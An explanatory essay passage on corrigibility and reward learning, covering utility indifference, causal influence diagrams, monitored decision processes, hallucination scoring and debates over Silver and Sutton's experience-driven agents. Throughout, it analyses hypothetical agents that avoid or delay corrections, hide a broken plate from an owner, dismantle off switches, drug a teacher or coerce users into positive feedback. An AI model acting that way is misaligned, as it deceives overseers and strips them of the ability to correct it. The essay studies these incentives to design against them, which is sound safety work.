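Armstrong had earlier proposed a method called indifference, in which the reward function does change but the agent receives compensation for the change. *Proper value learning through indifference*, his 2014 post, starts with a donor who gives £10 a day to a malaria charity and thinks the same money would do a tenth as much good at Oxfam. Someone who wants the £10 to go to Oxfam could offer to give £9 to the malaria charity in return. The donor values £9 to the malaria charity plus £10 to Oxfam exactly as much as £10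 to the malaria charity, and so has no reason to accept or refuse.

A designer can pay an agent directly in reward. If *u* is the old reward function and *v* is the new one, the agent's score after the change is

*v* − E(*v* | the change happens) + E(*u* | the change doesn't happen).

The second term cancels what the agent expects to earn under the new function, and the third gives it what it would have expected to earn under the old one. Armstrong defines "the change doesn't happen" by imagining that the instruction to change passes through a device with a minute chance of permanently blocking it. The agent estimates what it would earn in that rare case.

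For the cake-or-death agent, starting from equal weights, the payments work out like this:

| What happens | What the agent then does | Reward by the function it then has | Compensation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It doesn't ask | Causes three deaths | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| It asks and hears "cake" | Bakes one cake | 1 | −1 + 1.5 = 0.5 | 1.5 |
| It asks and hears "death" | Causes three deaths | 3 | −3 + 1.5 = −1.5 | 1.5 |

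The total is the same in every row, so the agent neither seeks the question nor avoids it, even if it knows what the answer will be. The compensation is fixed once the agent has changed, so it doesn't affect what the agent does next. An agent that hears "cake" will bake a cake, because that still earns more than causing deaths. Armstrong proves in general that the agent acts purely on *u* before the change and purely on *v* after it.

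According to the 2014 post, the correct formula for the compensatory reward subtracts the expected value of the new function, but an obvious first attempt subtracts that of the old one. Suppose the new function is the old one with 10 taken off every score. The agent would behave identically under both, but with the first attempt it would lose 10 by changing and so would resist. If the new function added 10, the agent would give up as much as 10 to get it.

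Armstrong and O'Rourke apply the method to the concert robot by switching its reward from wristbands to drinks once the guest is past the door. A guest with a wristband is then worth 1 at the bar, and the correction subtracts 1, so the robot has no reason to hand out extra wristbands. It will still serve whoever has one.

A commenter on the 2014 post argued for this over treating the true reward function as a fixed, unknown fact, because defining that fact safely would take a very advanced understanding of AI. For an early system, it is much easier to describe an input that programmers can change, and indifference keeps the system from interfering with it.

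### What an indifferent agent neglects

The agent in the table would ask a question only if asking did not reduce its reward at all. If asking reduced its reward by 0.1, it would cause three deaths without asking, although an agent with Bayesian weights would expect to gain 0.5 from the answer. Someone else therefore has to make sure the agent hears the answer. Armstrong suggests adding a separate, adjustable desire to learn. This would upset the balance, but the designer could at least calculate by how much.

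Indifference also gives the agent no reason to protect the means people use to correct it. Suppose a household robot receives new instructions through an intercom and could earn an extra 0.01 reward by using the intercom's battery in its vacuum cleaner. Its expected reward is the same whether or not new instructions ever arrive, so it takes the battery. Armstrong recognised that an indifferent machine won't guard its off switch and might dismantle it for raw materials. He also credited Nate Soares and colleagues with pointing out that such an agent might build other agents that lack the part for updating values.

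The agent neglects its own future in the same way. If the robot's job is to tidy today and cook tomorrow, it will throw out all the food today to make the fridge slightly tidier, because the compensation cancels any loss in tomorrow's cooking. Armstrong calls this a feature of the design, though perhaps an undesirable one.

The robot can also wait for an opportunity it will never take. Suppose it can tidy either one room today or two rooms tomorrow, but will be switched from tidying to cooking overnight. Its compensation tomorrow will depend on what it would have earned by continuing to tidy, which is more if it waits. So it leaves today's room untidied, and after the switch it doesn't tidy tomorrow's rooms either.

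The moment at which the designer calculates the compensation also matters. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a simple version in which a robot that shuts down receives the reward it would otherwise expect after reaching the button. Suppose the robot would expect a reward of 5 after entering the room with the button and 6 if it stayed out. Giving it 5 for shutting down removes any reason to resist inside the room, but it still gains 1 by never going in. The paper suggests basing the compensation on the reward the robot would get by avoiding shutdown altogether.

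One objection to the 2014 post was that an indifferent agent wouldn't resist a saboteur or an accident that changed its values. Armstrong replied that the compensation would apply only to changes made in an approved way, such as through certain conversations with certain people, and that the agent would resist any others. The designer then has to define an approved conversation well enough that a capable agent can't fake one.

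The compensation may not last, either. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that an agent could delete the correction without expecting to gain or lose any reward. They suggest leaving a small part of the new reward uncorrected, so that the agent has a reason to keep the correction. If the cake-or-death agent kept 1% of its new reward, hearing "cake" would be worth 1.51 and hearing "death" 1.53. The agent would have a reason to ask, but also a slight reason to steer the answer towards "death". *All the indifference designs*, a forum post that collects these proposals, leaves open which of them an agent would keep if it could remove them by pressing a button.

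### Scoring the future by today's reward function

Everitt and colleagues looked for designs in which the agent has no reason to tamper with its reward function, however capable it becomes. They draw a causal influence diagram for each design, with arrows from causes to effects and special symbols for the agent's actions and rewards. An agent can have an incentive to influence a variable only if that variable lies on a path of arrows from one of the agent's actions to its reward. Even then, whether the incentive exists depends on the numbers in the model.

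One example illustrates the designs on a grid where an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the agent's initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. Visiting the user corrects the reward function. The agent can also step on two squares that directly change the rewards for rocks and diamonds.

| How the agent chooses | What it does |
|---|---|
| Collects reward from whatever function applies at each moment | Makes both objects rewarding and gathers both |
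| Scores the future by its present function, expecting its later choices to follow later functions | Avoids the user and gathers rocks |
| Scores the future by its present function, planning as if that function will never change | Meets the user and gathers diamonds |
| Treats the user's correction as evidence about a fixed, unknown reward function | Visits the user as soon as possible and gathers diamonds |
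| Uses the function it would have had after going to the user and staying there | Predicts the correction and gathers diamonds |

The agent in the second row knows that a correction would change what it does, and it makes the same mistake as the delivery robot that avoided its owner.

The agent in the third row ignores that change. It plans as though it will go on gathering rocks, so a correction makes no difference to its expected reward and it has no reason to prevent one. Under this design, the cake-or-death agent expects 1.5 from three deaths whether or not it asks, so it is as indifferent as before, but without any compensation. *Indifference and compensatory rewards* shows that the compensation equals the difference between the values the agent expects before and after a change, which is zero if its estimates ignore the change.

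Like the compensated agent, this agent has no reason to seek a correction. In the example, it meets the user because the user is standing in its way. If the user stood off to one side, the agent would walk past and gather rocks.

Everitt and colleagues suggest that Q-learning may naturally produce agents that ignore future changes in this way. But Q-learning alone isn't enough. The child on the grid still learned to avoid its parents, because the researchers scored it by the reward function that applied at the end of the episode and let it learn how asking changed that function.

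The guarantee also requires that the reward function affect the world only through the agent's actions. If people can inspect the function, for instance, the agent may change it to persuade them that the agent will cooperate.

The agents in the last two rows have uninfluenceable learning processes. They can plan for a correction before it comes, which may make them more careful about side effects. Their only reason to influence what the user tells them is to make it more informative. This is usually welcome, but Everitt and colleagues warn that an agent might forcefully interrogate the user.

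Treating corrections as evidence, as in an assistance game, has another drawback. The agent never observes the true reward function, so it can't learn from experience how the user's words relate to it. The designer has to specify that relation, and if it is wrong, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative. The guarantee also assumes that the agent's reward doesn't depend on the evidence itself. The agent that drugged its teacher to get smiles violates this assumption. Armstrong, who translated this framework into the one from the 2020 paper, notes that Everitt and colleagues divide the agent's observations into data about the reward function and states for that function to score. The 2020 paper makes no such division.

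### Learning first and acting later

A simpler solution is to finish learning the reward function before the agent acts on it, as in the basic recipe for RLHF. This needs no default policy, compensation or estimate of what people would have said.

But the finished reward function may be wrong, and people often discover the mistake from the agent's behaviour. If a household robot learns on Monday that its owner likes a clear floor, and on Friday there is a baby's blanket on the floor, it cannot learn that the blanket should stay.

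Developers who repeat the cycle with new answers keep most of the protection as long as each version of the robot optimises only for the reward it can earn before the next round. If it also optimises for reward from later rounds, the incentive to steer the answers returns, because its behaviour can affect the answers that determine that reward. Everitt and colleagues expect many of their results to carry over in some form to systems that gather data and learn in separate phases, but they leave the details to later work.

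### Letting people change the rule

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a learning process will almost certainly be riggable if people can modify it while the agent is running. People use what they see to decide whether to change the process, and the agent affects what they see.

Suppose a robot's rule currently rewards only tidying, which can earn it 10. The robot breaks a plate. If the owner finds the pieces, there is a 20% chance that the owner will change the rule to reward only cooking, which can earn the robot 1. Leaving the pieces where they are is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 1 = 8.2, and hiding them is worth 10. The robot would give up as much as 1.8 of reward to keep the owner from finding out.

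Designers who want an unriggable process therefore have to settle a lot in advance. Armstrong and colleagues point out that even a rule as simple as "ask a parent" requires definitions of "ask" and "parent" that the agent can apply to the real world. A designer who gets one of these definitions wrong needs to be able to change it later, but that ability makes the process riggable.

Everitt and colleagues propose a combination that makes this conflict less severe. The agent has an uninfluenceable learning process, but it plans as if that process will never be replaced. If the learning goes wrong, people can substitute a rule that keeps the current reward function until they change it by hand. In the example of the broken plate, the robot would expect 10 whether or not the owner found the pieces, so it wouldn't give up any reward to hide them or to keep them in view. It might still clear them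 away while tidying. The owner's decision would still depend on what the robot did, so the process as a whole would still be riggable, but the robot would ignore that effect when choosing what to do.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest looking for learning processes that are "almost unriggable" but easier to specify and to change. The parent example shows how this might work. Each shift of 0.01 in the expected banker weight is worth 0.09 to the child. If no choice of parent could shift the weight by more than 0.01, a penalty of 0.1 for going to the more convenient parent would stop the child from steering the answer. But a limit on the average weights would not help with the chess agent.

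## Do trained systems behave this way?

The child on the grid learned to avoid its parents because the researchers gave it a learning process that made avoiding them pay. To find the same behaviour in another trained system, an experiment would have to show three things:

- What the system learns changes what earns it reward, and the system can affect what it learns.
- The system can predict the direction of the change, either by planning or from earlier attempts.
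- The system acts on that prediction. It asks less when it expects an answer that would lower its reward, and more when it expects one that would raise it.

The child meets all three conditions, but no published system outside small simulated worlds is known to meet them. Some language models do things that look similar, but for other reasons.

| System | Does what it learns change what earns it reward? | Can it predict the change? | Does it act on the prediction? |
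|---|---|---|---|
| The child on the grid | Yes | Yes, from earlier episodes | Yes |
| Language models that answer without asking | No | – | – |
| Language models that guess | No | – | – |
| Agents that pay to see their reward | No | – | – |
| Proposed agents whose users adjust their reward | Yes | Probably, if they are capable enough | Unknown |

### Assistants that answer when they should ask

People often leave out something an assistant needs to know. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, tested what five language models do when this happens. They took 142 factual questions and wrote a second version of each that left out the person or thing it was about. For example, a question about which tribe Geronimo was a chief of became "Of which tribe was this chief?"

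The models asked for the missing information, or declined to answer, on 33.7% of the incomplete questions. They answered the rest, and 52.0% of those answers were wrong, compared with 39.1% of their answers to the complete questions. Only 27 of the 471 answers to incomplete questions stated an assumption or mentioned that something was missing.

These figures may not reflect how often the models would ask in ordinary use. Their instructions were to answer "accurately and concisely", which may have discouraged questions, and some of the incomplete versions still contained strong hints. The researchers also relabeled 247 replies, mostly because the raters had marked requests for information as wrong answers.

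One likely cause is training. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) points out that RLHF mainly rewards single replies, which gives a model little reason to ask anything. Suppose a request has two possible meanings, and the model thinks one of them is 70% likely. A rater gives 1 for the right answer, 0 for the wrong one and 0.3 for a sensible question. Answering at once scores 0.7 on average, more than the 0.3 for asking. But if the score covers the whole conversation, asking scores 0.9, because it leads to the right answer one turn later, minus 0.1 for the user's extra time.

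Wu and colleagues show the same effect in a programming task. A user wants a function that splits a text file into words. One reply gives a complete program, which also changes the text to lower case and removes common words, though the user didn't ask for either. The other reply asks about the details first. The program scores higher on immediate helpfulness. Both replies score zero on completing the task, because the program is wrong and the second reply doesn't contain one yet. When replies are scored by looking two or three turns ahead, the question scores much higher.

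Their training method uses scores of this last kind. A second language model plays a user with a particular goal, and the method simulates how the conversation might continue after each possible reply. The score rises if the conversation achieves the goal and if a third model judges it engaging, and falls as the conversation gets longer.

Wu and colleagues trained a fairly small Meta model, Llama-3.1-8B, in this way. The table compares the original model, the same model with instructions to ask questions, and one of the trained versions.

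| Measure | Original model | Told to ask questions | Trained on whole conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs that passed their tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Correct answers to maths problems | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |

Simulated users may be easier to help than real ones, so the researchers also ran a study in which 201 people wrote documents with an assistant. The trained model increased satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time people spent by 10.4%. Some participants still complained that it asked for information they had already given.

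The trained model also asks more often when it doesn't need to. On a separate set of questions, it asked for clarification on 52.8% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16.3% for the original model. But it answered only 72.3% of the clear questions directly, down from 90.4%. If failing to ask about an ambiguous question is as bad as asking about a clear one, the training helps only when more than about a third of the questions are ambiguous.

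Later methods have tried to teach models which questions are worth asking. *SpeakRL* (2025) uses rewards to guide when a model asks and what it asks. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) trains models using counterfactual information gain. Information gain usually means how much an answer reduces uncertainty, so a reward of this kind would give the child nothing for asking its mother a question when it already knows the answer.

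An assistant that doesn't ask questions resembles the child because it passes up information that would help it do what someone wants. But in Wu and colleagues' simulations, the user's goal is fixed before the conversation starts, so an answer would reveal the goal without changing it. Scoring each reply on its own also discourages all questions, while the child avoids only those likely to get an unwelcome answer.

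The assistant's reluctance to ask also seems to have a different cause from the child's refusal. Scoring the whole conversation makes the assistant more willing to ask, but the child refused even though the researchers scored it on its complete episode.

An assistant could have the child's incentive if its developers scored each conversation against what the user wanted at the end. Suppose a user wants a difficult program that the assistant can write correctly 30% of the time, but would settle for a simpler one that it gets right 90% of the time. Talking the user into the simpler program would raise the assistant's expected score from 0.3 to 0.9. Wu and colleagues' measure of task success avoids this by comparing the result with a fixed solution.

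### Guessing instead of saying "I don't know"

Language models also give confident answers when they lack the information. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked one model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

They argue that the usual scoring rewards guessing. If a correct answer earns 1 and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, a guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* on average, so even a 1% chance of being right makes guessing the better choice. Of the ten popular language model tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, though possibly less than for a fair answer containing a false claim.

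Their remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers and tell the model the penalty. If the designer wants an answer only when the model is more than *t* confident, the penalty should be *t*/(1 − *t*). Guessing is then worth

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 3. A model that is 60% confident would expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 from answering, so it should say "I don't know" and get 0.

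The choice of scoring rule can make a large difference. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of factual questions.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Score per 100 questions with 1 point off for each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 |

The last column is calculated from OpenAI's figures. o4-mini scores slightly higher if only correct answers count, although it gives almost three times as many wrong ones.

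Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested whether stating the scoring rule changes which design scores better. They gave all 4,326 SimpleQA questions to each of four models that were leading systems in late 2025. They then added a check in which the model answers twice and gives no definite answer if the two answers disagree. Under ordinary scoring, the check reduced both errors and correct answers, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the researchers stated the scoring rule in each question, the check improved the score at every penalty they tried.

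Without the check, the models did give fewer answers when the penalty for wrong ones was higher. But Kalai and colleagues found that, at penalties of 3 and 9, all four would have scored higher by never answering. The scoring incentive therefore can't fully explain the guessing. Either the models guessed even when their own confidence implied that it would lower their expected score, or they were overconfident.

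Some guessing begins before a model receives any reward, in the first stage of training, when it learns to predict text. Kalai and colleagues show that, under simplified assumptions, this stage produces errors even when the text contains none. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model at this stage should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, because birthdays follow no pattern it could learn.

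A model that guesses an answer resembles the household robot that tossed a coin to decide which chore counted, because both treat an open question as settled. But the robot's learning process then counted whichever chore the coin picked as the right one, whereas a model's guess has no effect on the answer key. If the model gives 7 March as someone's birthday, it earns the point only if the person happens to have been born that day.

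The model's wording may still mislead the user. In Sadi and colleagues' experiment, 75.3% of wrong answers contained no expression of doubt. The models expressed doubt in 27.3% of wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22.3% of wrong answers to complete ones, which isn't a clear difference. A reader couldn't easily tell when a model had guessed. This shows that the models communicated uncertainty poorly, but not that they controlled what earns reward.

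### When seeing the reward costs something

Some reinforcement learning agents must choose whether to see their reward. Researchers usually model an agent's task as a Markov decision process, in which the next situation and the reward depend only on the current situation and the agent's action. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) describes an extension that adds a monitor, which determines whether the agent sees the reward it earns. The agent can also receive a separate reward from the monitor, such as a penalty for using it.

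In an example from *Beyond Optimism* (2024), an agent can press a button to turn monitoring on. It then sees its rewards, but it loses some reward for being monitored. The best policy is to leave the monitor off and go to the square with the positive reward, because the agent receives that reward even if it can't see it.

This can look like the child's refusal to ask, but here the agent is deciding whether information is worth the reward it would give up. Suppose an agent gets ten pulls, each on one of two levers. One lever gives 1 each time and the other gives nothing, and the agent assigns a 90% probability to the left one being the lever that gives 1. Monitoring one pull subtracts 2 from the total. Pulling the left lever ten times without monitoring is worth 9 on average.

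If the agent monitors the first pull, it will know which lever gives reward. It has a 90% chance of having picked the right lever and earning 10 − 2 = 8. Otherwise it gets nothing from the first pull and switches levers, earning 9 − 2 = 7. The average is 7.9, which is less than the 9 it would average without monitoring. If it were only 60% sure of the left lever, it would average 6 without monitoring and 7.6 with it. The agent should monitor whenever it is less than about 78% sure.

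The agent refuses here because it is already fairly sure, and it doesn't matter which answer it expects. It would make the same choice if it were 90% sure of the right lever. If monitoring carried no penalty, it would never have a reason to refuse. The child, in contrast, can refuse a question that carries no penalty, or accept a penalty to hear an answer it already knows.

*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) illustrates the difference with the example of a supervisor who normally tells the agent its reward. If the supervisor leaves, the agent stops seeing the reward, but it should keep doing what the supervisor would have rewarded.

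In another example, the agent can never see the result of one of its actions. Going up leads to gold, going right leads to a snake, and going left leads to either a snake or a treasure worth more than the gold, but the agent can never observe which. Under the paper's method, the agent assumes the worst about going left and goes up, so it may miss the treasure.

A small change in the design would bring back the child's incentive. If unseen rewards counted as zero, an agent that expected to lose 5 for breaking a plate would avoid the loss by turning the monitor off first. An agent that expected to earn 5 for washing a plate would give up as much as 5 in reward to turn the monitor on, even if it already knew what the monitor would show. Monitored decision processes avoid both incentives because every reward counts whether or not the agent sees it.

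### Letting users adjust the reward as the agent acts

David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading reinforcement learning researchers, have the closest current plan to the agents in Armstrong and colleagues' paper. Their 2025 book chapter, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, proposes agents that learn mainly from their own experience instead of human data. The agents' reward would come from measurements of the world, such as profits, exam results or a person's heart rate.

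Rewarding a single measurement wouldn't make the agent do whatever a user wanted, so Silver and Sutton suggest a reward function that adapts. A neural network would compute the reward from the agent's interactions with the user and the world. If the user asked to get fitter, for example, the network might combine their heart rate, sleep and step count. The user could then say how satisfied they were, and this feedback would adjust the network. Silver and Sutton expect this to correct mistakes in the reward, with a small amount of human feedback guiding a large amount of learning.

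Under this plan, what the agent learns from the user's feedback would change what earns it reward, and the agent's behaviour would affect that feedback. A capable agent could probably also predict the feedback. No one knows whether it would act on that prediction, because the plan is a sketch and not a trained system.

The fitness example shows how the incentive could arise. Suppose the reward function counts steps, and the agent gets a reward of 10 a week by urging the user to walk more. The user is getting exhausted, and if they report this, the function will start to reward sleep, which the agent can do little about, and the agent's reward will fall to 2 a week. If the agent scores each future week by the function that will then apply, it gains 8 for each week it delays the report. An agent that planned as though the function would never change, as in one of Everitt and colleagues' designs,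 would gain nothing from the delay.

Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of this type of agent, argues in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) that the plan would fail. He points out that a fitness agent could score well by forcing its user to exercise and preventing them from changing its goal. If the reward counted steps on a wearable tracker, the agent could take the tracker and attach it to a paint shaker.

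Silver and Sutton might answer that the user's feedback would correct such behaviour. In a podcast interview that Byrnes quotes, Silver describes an agent making too many paperclips. Silver says that as soon as this began to distress people, their feedback would change the agent's reward and it would stop. He adds that he doesn't claim to have the answers and that making such systems safe will take an enormous amount of research.

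Byrnes has two replies, each to a different version of the plan. In one version, the feedback only selects a reward function from a fixed range, perhaps by setting the weight of each of 100 measurements. He argues that if every function in that range leads a powerful agent to do something dangerous, choosing carefully among them doesn't help. He supports this with examples rather than a general proof, and says he may have misunderstood how the two levels would work.

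In the other version, which Silver and Sutton suggest in a footnote, human feedback could be the agent's single overall objective. This version is uninfluenceable because it has only one reward function. But Byrnes points out that the agent could force people to give positive feedback, or change them so that they did, like the agent that drugged its teacher to get smiles.

Byrnes also considers limiting the agent to short-term goals, such as improving the user's fitness over the next hour. As with repeated rounds of RLHF, a short enough horizon would remove the incentive to steer later feedback. But the agent would lose much of its ability to make long-term plans, which Silver and Sutton consider one of the main benefits of their approach.

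His warning is about future agents that learn mainly by reinforcement. He thinks current language models get most of their behaviour from human writing, so he doesn't expect them to pursue reward in the same way.

### Do trained agents aim at reward?

The arguments about Silver and Sutton's plan mostly assume that a trained agent will try to get as much reward as it can. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, disputes this. During training, reward strengthens whatever behaviour came before it. A robot that earns reward for putting mugs in the sink may therefore come to value having mugs in the sink without ever valuing reward. Such a robot would get nothing it values from a trick that only increased its reward.

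One reply is that reward rarely matches a simple goal exactly. For example, people who rate a language model's answers sometimes prefer a flattering answer to an accurate one. A model that predicts which answer the rater will prefer can score slightly higher than one that only tries to be accurate, so over many rounds training should favour it. But training may also favour simpler behaviour, and this could outweigh a small difference in reward. The reply therefore doesn't show that an agent will always end up aiming at reward.

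The grid experiment suggests another reply to Turner's objection. The child learned to avoid its parents by trial and error, which didn't require it to value reward. The objection therefore matters less for behaviour that an agent has already tried during training than for new behaviour, such as a first attempt to keep a user from reporting exhaustion. An agent that hasn't tried this needs some other reason to do it, such as a goal that the report would threaten.

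An agent that doesn't care about reward could still have such a reason. Many people avoid addictive drugs because they don't want to end up craving them, even though they expect the drugs to feel good. Byrnes adds that some people with an alcohol problem take disulfiram, a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant. In both cases, people act on their current values by avoiding something their brains would reward.

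A robot that had come to value tidying might likewise avoid feedback that would train it to value cooking, even if cooking would earn it more reward. The child would never avoid an answer for that reason, because under its formula more reward is always better.

An experiment could separate the two motives by letting an agent avoid feedback that would both change its task and increase its reward. An agent that aims at reward should accept the feedback, while one that aims to keep its present goal should avoid it.
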